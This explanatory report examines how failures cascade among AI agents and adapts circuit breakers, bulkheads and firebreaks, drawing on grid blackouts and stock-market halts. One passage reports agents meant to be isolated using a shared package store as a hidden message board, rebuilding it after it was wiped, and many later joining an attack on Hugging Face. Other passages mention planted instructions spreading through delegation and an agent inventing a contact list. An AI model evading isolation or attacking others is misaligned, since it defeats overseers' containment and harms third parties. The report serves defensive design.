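# Circuit breakers, bulkheads and firebreaks for containing failures among AI agents

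## How failures spread among AI agents and what each device does

Circuit breakers, bulkheads and firebreaks limit the spread of failures in systems whose parts depend on one another. A circuit breaker cuts a connection, a bulkhead divides the system into compartments, and a firebreak leaves a gap that a failure cannot cross. All three guard against cascades, in which one part's failure makes other parts fail, and those failures cause still more. Power grids, stock exchanges and cloud services have long relied on such devices, and researchers are now adapting them to groups of AI agents.

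An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and observes the result before planning again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop and turns the model's text into actions. The harness can help contain failures by enforcing a hard limit, a cap that applies regardless of what text the model produces.

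A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that pass messages, tasks or files to one another. They can do this directly or through a shared folder that one agent writes to and another reads. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that few companies were connecting agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, where one agent hands sub-tasks to several worker agents. Agents serving different employees could also affect one another by accident through shared documents, calendars and code.

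### Load, content and correlated action

Failures spread among agents in three ways, and a device that stops one of them may do nothing about the others.

Load, the volume of requests, can spread a failure even though every request may be correct and harmless. If a flight database slows down, every agent that queries it has to wait, and each waiting request holds memory and a network connection. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for cloud software developers, describes how blocked requests can exhaust such resources until unrelated parts of the system fail too. Retries make this worse by sending more traffic to a database that is already overloaded. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the design aim as not magnifying a small percentage of failures into a complete outage. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises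 developers to cap the number of retries because backlogs can produce metastable failures, which sustain themselves after the original trigger has ended.

Failures spread through content when an agent accepts a false claim or a harmful instruction in a message and works from it. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Reid and colleagues also describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with its name, and every agent that found the file treated it as proof that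 the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

That episode involved no attacker, but planted instructions can spread the same way. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a paper on error cascades, notes that such instructions can pass through several rounds of delegation and override what the system was meant to do. Content can also decay gradually, with no single decisive error. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and, after each rewrite, answered the same ten factual questions per article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how quickly current models would lose accuracy.

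Correlated action means that many agents act the same way at once because they respond alike to the same signal. For example, a thousand trading agents might all sell when a price drops by 2%, though none has sent another a message. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the problem could grow if a handful of models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. Kim and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Test answers are only indirect evidence of how agents would act in a market, but the result suggests that a large group of agents may be less independent than its size implies. Containing correlated action requires interrupting something the agents share, such as the market they trade on or the service they all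 call, because cutting the links between agents does not help.

In practice, the three mix. A false report that a payment has failed is a content problem, but if fifty agents believe it and resend the payment, it also becomes a load problem for the bank's server.

### Positive feedback and the reproduction number

A cascade grows through positive feedback, in which a process's output becomes its input and makes the next output larger. Failed requests lead to retries, which cause more requests to fail. When three agents repeat a false claim, it looks better supported to a fourth. *CASPIAN* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks that cascade through multi-agent systems, describes early errors that become self-reinforcing across agents and turns.

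Whether such a process grows or dies out depends on its reproduction number, a measure from epidemiology that gives the average number of further agents one affected agent affects. If this number stays constant at *R*, one affected agent leads on average to *R*ⁿ new ones in round *n*. At 1.5, the fifth round adds about 7.6 affected agents (1.5⁵), which brings the total to about twenty, and the cascade is still growing. At 0.8, the fifth round adds about 0.3 (0.8⁵), and the whole cascade reaches at most four further agents on average, however long it runs, because the sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on never exceeds 4.

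The average number of agents to which an affected agent spreads false content is roughly the number that read its output multiplied by the share of those readers that accept it and pass it on. If there are six readers and one in four does so, the result is 1.5. Removing three of the six links, or adding a check that catches half of the false outputs, lowers it to 0.75. A cascade shrinks when this number is below 1, so containment can work without being perfect. At 1.5, stopping more than a third of transmissions is enough.

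The simple formula has limits. An average hides the agents with unusually many readers. A coordinating agent that hands tasks to thirty workers can mislead all thirty in one round, even if the system's average is below one. Growth also slows as unaffected agents run out. For load, the natural unit to count is the request, and a backlog grows when each failed request leads to more than one further failure. The number is least useful for correlated action, because all the agents may act in the first round.

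### What each device cuts, and when

The devices differ in when they act and in what they cut.

| Device | When it acts | What it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Bulkhead | Before the failure, permanently | Shared use of resources or permissions |
| Firebreak | Before the failure | Links between agents, or some of the agents |
| Rate limit | Set in advance; takes effect when traffic exceeds the cap | Requests or actions above the cap |
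| Circuit breaker | During the failure, when a measured quantity crosses a limit | A connection, until the breaker restores it |
| Quarantine | During the failure, when an output looks suspect | That output's path to other agents |

A bulkhead is named after the watertight walls inside a ship's hull. In software, it can be a separate pool of connections for each tool, so that a slow flight database ties up only its own pool, or a separate set of passwords for each team of agents. A firebreak, named after the cleared strip in a forest, removes the path along which a failure would spread. For example, two teams with no channel between them cannot pass each other a false claim. Both devices work even if no one notices that something has gone wrong. They also have drawbacks even when nothing is failing, since one pool cannot use another's spare connections and separated teams cannot exchange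 useful messages.

A rate limit caps how many requests or actions a system accepts in a given time. Reid and colleagues count rate limits on single agents among circuit breakers, but a rate limit keeps accepting requests up to its cap, while a circuit breaker that has cut the connection accepts none. Quarantine holds back only a suspect output until a person or program has checked it, and lets the rest of the traffic through.

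"Circuit breakers" is also the name of an unrelated technique that interrupts harmful representations, the internal patterns behind dangerous outputs, inside a single model.

### The three states of a software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and the service it calls. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing the design. Its three states take their names from electrical circuits, where current flows when the circuit is closed. When the breaker is closed, it lets requests through and counts failures. When it is open, it returns an error immediately without calling the service. When it is half-open, it lets a few trial requests through to test whether the service has recovered.

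Suppose an AI agent that books travel calls a flight-search tool through a circuit breaker. The breaker's trip rule, the measurement and threshold that make it cut the connection, is five failures within a minute. Once tripped, the breaker stays open, blocking calls, for thirty seconds at a time. It closes again after two successful trial calls in a row.

- **10:00:00, closed.** The tool stops answering. The agent tries five times over the next forty seconds, and each call times out.
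- **10:00:40, open.** The fifth failure trips the breaker. The agent's sixth call gets an immediate error, so the agent can tell the customer about the delay or turn to another part of the trip.
- **10:01:10, half-open.** The timer runs out and the breaker lets one call through. It fails, so the breaker opens again and restarts the timer.
- **10:01:40, half-open.** Two trial calls succeed. The breaker closes and sets its count back to zero.

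The half-open state exists because a recovering service may be able to handle only a little traffic. Microsoft points out that the service could fail again if all the waiting requests arrived at once.

How well a breaker works depends largely on its trip rule. The breaker in the worked example in *Circuit Breaker* opens after five timeouts with no success in between. The article also suggests tripping on the rate of failure, such as 50%, or setting separate thresholds for different errors, such as ten for timeouts and three for failed connections. A threshold that is too low causes false trips, where the breaker opens when nothing is wrong. A breaker can also block too much. Microsoft gives the example of a database split into independent parts behind a single breaker. When one part fails, the breaker may block access to the others, which are working normally.

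This kind of breaker measures only whether calls succeed. If the flight-search tool promptly returned invented flights, every call would count as a success and the breaker would stay closed. The standard design therefore protects against load, but containing false content requires a different measurement.

### Five questions for every case

Relays in a power grid and checks on an agent's messages share few mechanisms, but the same five questions apply to both: what spreads, what the device measures, what it cuts off, what is lost as a result, and how the system is reconnected.

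A few seconds can change what to cut and how much the cut disrupts. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested several cuts on a smart-home system. A planning agent had written a device schedule with one corrupted entry. A household assistant, which answered questions and switched a desk lamp, read the schedule and kept the error in its memory from one turn of conversation to the next. A separate automation agent ran two other devices and never read the schedule.

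When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct and prevented any faulty lamp commands. When the alarm came fifteen seconds after the assistant had begun work, 13 faulty lamp commands followed despite the same block, as many as with no intervention. Blocking every device command stopped those 13 but also stopped all 10 of the automation agent's legitimate commands. Zhan and colleagues' own system records what each agent has read. Its quarantine stopped the 13 faulty commands and let the 10 legitimate ones through, but it also halted the assistant. The test supplied the system with the identity of the faulty schedule, which may be the hardest thing to find out in a real failure.

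Reconnection may happen through a trial call, a person's decision, or a rollback to a state saved before the failure. None of these helps much if the cause is still there. Zhan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident at OpenAI during internal cybersecurity tests on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents had legitimate credentials for a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the store. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

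## Protective relays and controlled separation in power grids

The software circuit breaker takes its name from the switch that opens an electrical circuit. On a high-voltage transmission line, a protective relay controls that switch. The relay measures the line's voltage and current, and when the readings match its settings for a fault, it trips the breakers and takes the line out of service. A fault is usually a short circuit, such as one caused by a tree touching the line, and the resulting current can melt the line. A relay can act in less than a tenth of a second, long before an operator could respond.

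### How a relay trips a line

The most common protective relay on transmission lines is the impedance relay, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains. This relay divides voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance, in ohms. A short circuit pulls the voltage down and drives the current up, so the impedance drops. In a simplified example, a line that normally runs at 200,000 volts and 1,000 amperes has an apparent impedance of 200 ohms. If a nearby short circuit changes the readings to 40,000 volts and 4,000 amperes, the impedance falls to 10 ohms and the relay trips.

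Impedance also indicates roughly how far away a fault is, because every extra mile of wire adds impedance. Engineers therefore give each relay three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end and trips after one to two seconds, as a backup in case the equipment on a neighboring line fails to clear a fault.

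A long reach makes a relay sensitive to heavy load as well as to faults. If demand doubles the current in the example to 2,000 amperes and the voltage sags to 160,000 volts, the apparent impedance is 80 ohms, even though the line has no fault. In 2003, relays on several Michigan lines had a reach of 88 ohms, enough to trip under those conditions. After that year's blackout, the company maintaining them cut the reach to 55 ohms, which would have kept the line in the example in service. A shorter reach provides weaker backup against distant faults.

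Most faults on the North American grid are temporary, so many breakers close again automatically within about half a second of opening. If the fault is still there, the relay trips the breaker again. Reclosing is like the trial call of a half-open software breaker, except that it tests the line with its full load.

### Why one lost line can take others with it

Opening a line does not reduce demand at the far end. The power shifts at once to the remaining routes and divides among them according to their impedances, regardless of their spare capacity.

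Suppose three lines with equal impedance carry 900 megawatts (MW) to a city, and each has a relay that trips above a fixed limit.

| Event | Line A (limit 350 MW) | Line B (limit 420 MW) | Line C (limit 600 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| A tree touches line A, which opens | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Line B opens on overload | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Line C opens on overload | 0 | 0 | 0 |

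After line A opens, B and C can together carry 1,020 MW, more than the city needs, but the city still loses all its power because half the load goes to a line that cannot carry that much. Disconnecting 100 MW of load as soon as A opened would have left 400 MW on each remaining line and kept the other 800 MW supplied.

Almost exactly this happened in Ontario on 9 November 1965. Five parallel lines carried power from a generating plant towards Toronto. When the load on one line exceeded 375 MW, a backup relay opened it. The operators did not know the relay was set to that limit. The other four lines tripped within 2.5 seconds, and the resulting power swings blacked out 30 million people.

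### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, three 345-kilovolt lines in northern Ohio failed within 36 minutes after touching overgrown trees. Harding-Chamberlin opened at 15:05:41 while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Hanna-Juniper opened at 15:32:03, and more than 1,200 megavolt-amperes of power (a unit close to the megawatt) shifted to other routes into Cleveland. Star-South Canton, which had already hit a tree and reclosed more than once, opened and stayed out at 15:41:35. The relays correctly opened the lines, since the short circuits were real. But FirstEnergy, the utility that owned the lines, had lost its alarm system, and its operators did not know about the first two failures.

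Power moved onto smaller lines, many of which failed too. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay opened Sammis-Star, the last 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the southeast. The line had no short circuit, but load above its emergency rating, combined with low voltage, had brought the apparent impedance within the relay's reach. The line was overloaded, so this was not quite a false trip, but an overloaded line can often keep working for some time before it sags into something. Another Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160–180% of its normal rating.

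In the next five minutes, zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays with a similarly long reach, opened another thirteen important lines. The loss of one of them at 16:09:06 raised the flow from Michigan into northern Ohio from 200 to 2,300 MW. Cleveland's last 345-kilovolt connection to Pennsylvania opened at 16:10:38.6. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could now draw outside power only through Ontario, around the north of Lake Erie. The flow from Ontario into Michigan, which had been at most 350 MW, peaked at 3,700 MW within a second.

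The surge also ran through the lines between Pennsylvania and New York, where relays responded to it as a fault. By 16:10:45 the Northeast and most of Ontario had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand.

The Task Force concluded that the long-reach relays greatly widened and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it. It judged that without them the grid might have held for 15 minutes to an hour, perhaps long enough for someone to recognize the problem and disconnect customers. The range is wide because wind, load and ground clearance affect how soon a hot line touches something. But relays also helped end the cascade. Once the lines into New York had opened, the surge had no path back to the south and west, where the grid stayed up.

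### Load shedding and the survival of islands

A grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment, and its frequency shows whether it is doing so. North American generators turn in step at 60 cycles per second, or hertz, and slow down when demand exceeds generation. Automatic load shedding responds by disconnecting preselected customers in steps. In 2003, the first step generally came at 59.3 hertz, and the schemes had to be able to disconnect at least 25–30% of demand. The last step came just above 57.5 hertz, where generators disconnect to avoid damage.

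Some utilities also shed load when local voltage falls, but the Cleveland-Akron area had no such scheme. According to the Task Force, shedding 1,500 MW there before the Sammis-Star line opened might have prevented the cascade. That is about a fortieth of the demand the blackout affected.

Once a region has separated, it becomes an electrical island and has to balance on its own. The islands of 2003 started from very different positions:

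- **New England and the Maritime Provinces** mostly stayed on. They had been exporting nearly 600 MW to New York, so they had generation to spare. Even so, operators had to disconnect another 505 MW by hand within half an hour.
- **Western New York** kept about half its load. Large hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence supported an island of about 5,700 MW, which later became the base for restarting both New York and Ontario. At first it had too much generation, and its frequency rose to 63.4 hertz, tripping five nuclear units.
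- **Eastern New York**, including New York City, had been importing power. Load shedding removed 7,115 MW, but generators kept tripping and most of the island went dark.
- **Ontario** shed 7,800 MW in two steps. It had lost 2,300 MW of hydroelectric generation to the western New York island, and was still sending 2,500 MW to Michigan and Ohio. It collapsed at 16:11:58, losing 22,500 MW of load.

Generators' own protection made it harder to balance supply and demand. Many generators had protection settings that were not coordinated with the load-shedding schemes, so they could disconnect even as those schemes cut off customers to keep them running.

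Québec escaped almost entirely because it connects to its neighbors through direct-current links, which do not carry frequency swings. These links act as a bulkhead, but they also prevent one side from instantly helping when the other loses a power station. The same trade-off appears in the theory of how many links two networks should share.

Planned islanding splits a grid along boundaries chosen in advance, so that each part keeps enough generation to meet its demand. Like load shedding, it involves a deliberate loss, in this case of the support that regions give one another. The Task Force used simulations to examine whether such a scheme could have stopped the 2003 cascade and concluded that it could not. Separation might itself have caused damaging power swings, and no signal that day would have triggered it in time. That finding concerns one very fast event, but planned islanding is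 difficult in general because the split has to come early, when the case for giving up a working connection is weakest.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power for a different reason, excessive voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls the blackout the first of its kind.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage, while generators can absorb it and lower the voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant's output fell, it absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose.

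Shortly after noon, power on the European grid began to oscillate. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports from Spain to France and by connecting more Spanish lines, 11 of them according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). This spread the load across more lines and raised the voltage. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest.

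Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the panel's findings, and ENTSO-E's own briefing give the sequence that followed.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage | 355 MW |
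| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect across several provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France open | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the system collapses | |

Each disconnection protected a plant's equipment but removed some of the absorption that had been holding the voltage down, which exposed other plants to even higher voltage. There was little margin to begin with, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and some generators were required to stay connected only up to that level. Some plants disconnected below the required limit, and others tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

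A simulation in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) supports the view that protection drove the cascade. When the plants' overvoltage relays were removed from the model, no plant tripped, although 690 MW of small solar installations still did. The model is approximate, and its voltages rose more slowly than the real ones. Removing the relays from real plants would be unwise because high voltage can damage equipment. The expert panel instead recommended checking the relay settings, adding automatic control of shunt reactors and making generators respond to voltage.

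Load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. It disconnected customers in response to falling frequency, a sign that Iberia was short of generation. Removing demand also reduces the load on lines, which raises voltage, and high voltage had caused the shortage. In the simulation, the remaining plants tripped as load shedding drove their voltage higher.

The alternating-current lines to France disconnected because the two systems were no longer in step. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that protective devices kept the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe, and that only a small part of southwestern France briefly lost power. But the direct-current link was set to a fixed power level, so it kept exporting from Spain for about three more seconds while Iberia was short of power. In all, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to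 the trade publication Digital Substation.

Separation from France does not always end this way. *Final report power system separation Iberia continental Europe 24 July 2021*, from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, describes how Iberia also split from the European grid on that date. Some customers lost supply, but the incident ranked a level below a blackout.

Restoration began at 12:44, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. Operators brought in power from France and Morocco and used black starts, in which a power station starts without outside electricity. They tried to build small islands around these stations and then join them, but several islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore power to these regions from their neighbors. The difficulties included failed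 telephone links and solar generation that operators could not control, according to Power Magazine. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at about 04:00.

### What corresponds among AI agents

Both blackouts involved protection that acted on local measurements and made matters worse elsewhere. The same could happen among AI agents. For example, three agents might check invoices, with a circuit breaker that removes any agent taking more than ten seconds to answer. If one crashes, the other two each receive 50% more work. If this slows them past ten seconds, the breaker removes them too, although neither is faulty. Automatic health checks in cloud services can remove healthy servers in a similar way. A better trip rule would distinguish slow answers from wrong ones and account for how much work the remaining agents can absorb.

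A system of AI agents can shed load by postponing or refusing low-priority jobs, in an order fixed beforehand, so that the agents can finish the rest. Iberia's experience suggests first checking that overload is the problem. If the agents are instead passing on a false claim, dropping the slowest jobs might remove the careful checks that would have caught it.

To survive as an island, a group of agents needs whatever its work depends on, such as tools, passwords, current data and someone to approve risky actions. A coding team cut off from the only agent that runs tests must either stop or release untested code. Giving each team its own tester costs more in normal times, as spare generation does, but it lets a separated team keep testing its code.

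Reconnection also needs care. In 2003, one Michigan line reclosed when the alternating currents on its two sides were 70 degrees out of phase, because it had no relay to check that they matched. Two teams of agents that have worked separately may likewise hold conflicting versions of the same file, which someone has to reconcile before the teams work together again.

The analogy fails when agents spread content, such as a false claim. Electrical load is conserved during the critical moments of a cascade, so when line A opened in the example, its 300 MW moved to B and C. A false claim is copied, so if an agent sends one to three others and software blocks one channel, the other two receive the same message as before and take on no extra burden. Cutting channels early is therefore less risky against false claims than against overload, although it still blocks the useful messages those channels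 would have carried.

Copying also makes the damage harder to undo. Opening a power line stops its current at once, but an agent that has already read a false claim can keep using it, as the household assistant did in the smart-home test by Zhan and colleagues. Distance protects agents less than it protects grids, because electrical swings weaken as they travel but a false claim can be copied repeatedly without changing. Agents restarted from the same files may also pick up the false claim again, whereas a dead grid no longer carries the voltage that brought it down.

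## Trading halts on stock exchanges

A trading halt is a circuit breaker for a market. When prices move too far, the exchange stops all buying and selling for a set time. This interrupts traders' correlated actions by closing the market they share. But traders, unlike electric current, can anticipate the breaker because they know the exchange's rules, so they can act before a halt begins.

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day. Connault's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* quotes their original aim, which was to increase the flow of information and give traders a better chance to assess it.

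A halt also interrupts automatic selling. A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Suppose a stock trades at $100 and stop-loss orders are waiting at $98, $96 and $94. If there are few buyers, the first sale may push the price down to $96, which sets off the second order, and so on. During a halt there are no trades, so no new price can set off the next order. Meanwhile, buyers can check whether any news explains the fall and decide what they are willing to pay. When they return, the market regains liquidity, the ability to absorb orders without a large change in price.

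### The rules in force in the United States

The market-wide rules compare the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, with its value at the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds. The middle column below shows the index level at each threshold if the previous close were 6,000.

| Fall from previous close | Index value | Length of halt |
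|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 5,580 | At least 15 minutes; no halt from 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% (Level 2) | 5,220 | At least 15 minutes; no halt from 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% (Level 3) | 4,800 | Rest of the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each cause only one halt a day, so after a halt at a 7% fall, the next comes at 13%. Stock options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, stop trading at the same time as shares.

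Single stocks have their own rules, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). The rules set a band around a reference price, normally the average over the previous five minutes, and exchanges reject trades outside it. For most of the day, the band is 5% either way for larger companies' stocks above $3, and 10% for smaller companies'. The LULD Plan, the official description of the rules, gives the example of a larger company's stock with a reference price of $25, which can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

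Suppose sellers keep lowering their offers until the cheapest is $23.75. The stock then enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the offers at that price, or the sellers cancel them, trading continues. Otherwise the stock's main exchange pauses trading everywhere for five minutes, and may add another five.

If the price instead drifts down until its five-minute average is $24, the band moves to $22.80–$25.20. A stock can therefore lose 10% over an hour without a pause. A slow fall of that size in the index would trigger the market-wide rules, because they measure the fall from a starting point that stays fixed all day.

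Different rules apply at night. Major US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, sets price bands of generally 20% between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The bands block trades outside them, but reaching the edge of a band does not pause the stock. An exchange can still halt a stock, which then stays closed until the night session ends, when more buyers are likely to be present.

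### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts and then began selling them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if trading rose from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales would rise from 900 to 1,800, even if no new buyers had arrived. The final official report, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), drew the lesson that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity.

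Buyers became scarce. In Senate testimony for the futures exchange CME, Duffy (2010) described how the E-mini's price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds.

*Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the futures and securities regulators, explains that the software checked whether the latest price would set off a series of stop-loss orders that could carry the price beyond a range of six points either way. It tripped when such a cascade was about to happen, whereas most market breakers trip after prices have fallen.

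The price began to recover after the pause. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure eased and buying interest rose, although the original program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group credited the pause with helping the recovery. Futures and stocks had fallen almost together until then, but stocks, which had no such mechanism, kept falling after futures stopped. CME was defending its own product, and a single episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the continued fall in stocks supports its account.

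The market-wide breaker never tripped because its first threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell only about 9%. Most stocks fell roughly in line with the market, but 14% of securities dropped at least 10% below their 2:40 price, some to one cent. Dealers who had to quote a buying price had posted placeholder bids they never expected anyone to use, and some sell orders reached those bids when other buyers left.

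Differences in trading rules between exchanges may have made this worse. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in stocks whose prices moved sharply, but other exchanges kept trading them at full speed. CFTC and SEC staff reported that some people thought the slowdown had sent orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it had given buyers time to gather. The regulators later introduced pauses for single stocks across all exchanges, which became Limit Up-Limit Down. They also lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts.

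### 24 August 2015: halts separate funds from their holdings

An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, owns a collection of stocks or other assets, and its own shares trade on an exchange. The share price normally stays close to the value of the assets behind it because traders can profit from any gap. If a fund's share costs $80 and the stocks behind it are worth $100, a trader can buy the share, sell the stocks and keep the difference. This works only if the trader can both buy the share and sell the stocks.

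On the morning of 24 August 2015, safeguards on the NYSE delayed the opening of nearly half of the securities that ETFs held, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. ETF prices fell rapidly. Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them ETFs. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said some of these products had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets.

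Missing prices were only part of the problem, since a large fund that tracks Nasdaq stocks also swung widely even though all Nasdaq stocks had opened on time. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an SEC staff paper (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), compared funds that paused with funds that did not. Funds in the quarter with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those in the quarter with the smallest. Funds in the quarter with the largest drops in the number of waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those in the quarter with the smallest.

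The best predictor of a pause was how closely a fund usually moved with the S&P 500. The quarter of funds that followed the index most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least closely. Gerig and Murphy suggest that investors who want to leave the US stock market quickly tend to sell the funds that follow the index closely, which would be correlated action.

Wider bands did not prevent the pauses. Of the 231 ETFs that paused in Gerig and Murphy's sample, 180 had their first pause in the opening 15 minutes, when the bands were twice their normal width. In February 2020, exchanges stopped doubling the bands in the morning.

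### China's four-day breaker in January 2016

China's market-wide breaker had a first threshold of 5%. MIT Sloan reports that it tripped on two of its first four days and that China then quickly abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied those two days, 4 and 7 January 2016, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. They found that the halts delayed price discovery, the process by which trading settles on a price, and contributed to volatility and speculation instead of stabilizing the market.

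The distance between thresholds may have mattered. China's second threshold, at 7%, closed the market. In 2016 an SEC advisory panel cited evidence that selling intensified as prices approached that level, because traders wanted to finish trading before the threshold was reached.

The United States had used closely spaced thresholds before. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms prepared at the SEC's request, describes what happened on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m., a 4.54% fall in the Dow halted trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the fall had passed 7% and the second threshold closed the market for the day. Reviewers later thought the small gap between the thresholds, and the prospect of an early close, might have added to the selling.

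### The four US halts of March 2020

US exchanges had no further market-wide halts until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days within two weeks. The MWCB Working Group gives these figures:

| Date | Trading halted | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
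| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The index fell below the 7% level after every halt, but never reached 13%. Prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The calming effect is hard to test because no one knows how prices would have moved without a halt. The group was also assessing its own members' system.

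On 16 March trading halted one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 stocks had traded on their main exchange. The exchanges considered exempting the first 15 minutes of the day from the rules. They decided against it because prices are often most volatile then and traders had become familiar with the existing rules.

### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is a rush to sell before an expected halt, which brings the halt closer. A circuit breaker can therefore help cause the failure it is meant to contain. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 5%. An investor who has borrowed money to buy shares, and may have to repay it that afternoon, cannot sell if the market closes. Selling immediately removes that risk. If enough investors do the same, the index's loss reaches 6%, a halt becomes more likely, and others have a stronger reason to sell.

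*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors take the possibility of a halt into account when they trade. As the price nears the threshold that triggers a halt, volatility rises sharply, trading activity jumps and returns become increasingly skewed towards large losses. In an earlier version of the model, from a 2017 paper of the same title by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) also models a price that responds to investors' estimates of how likely a halt is.

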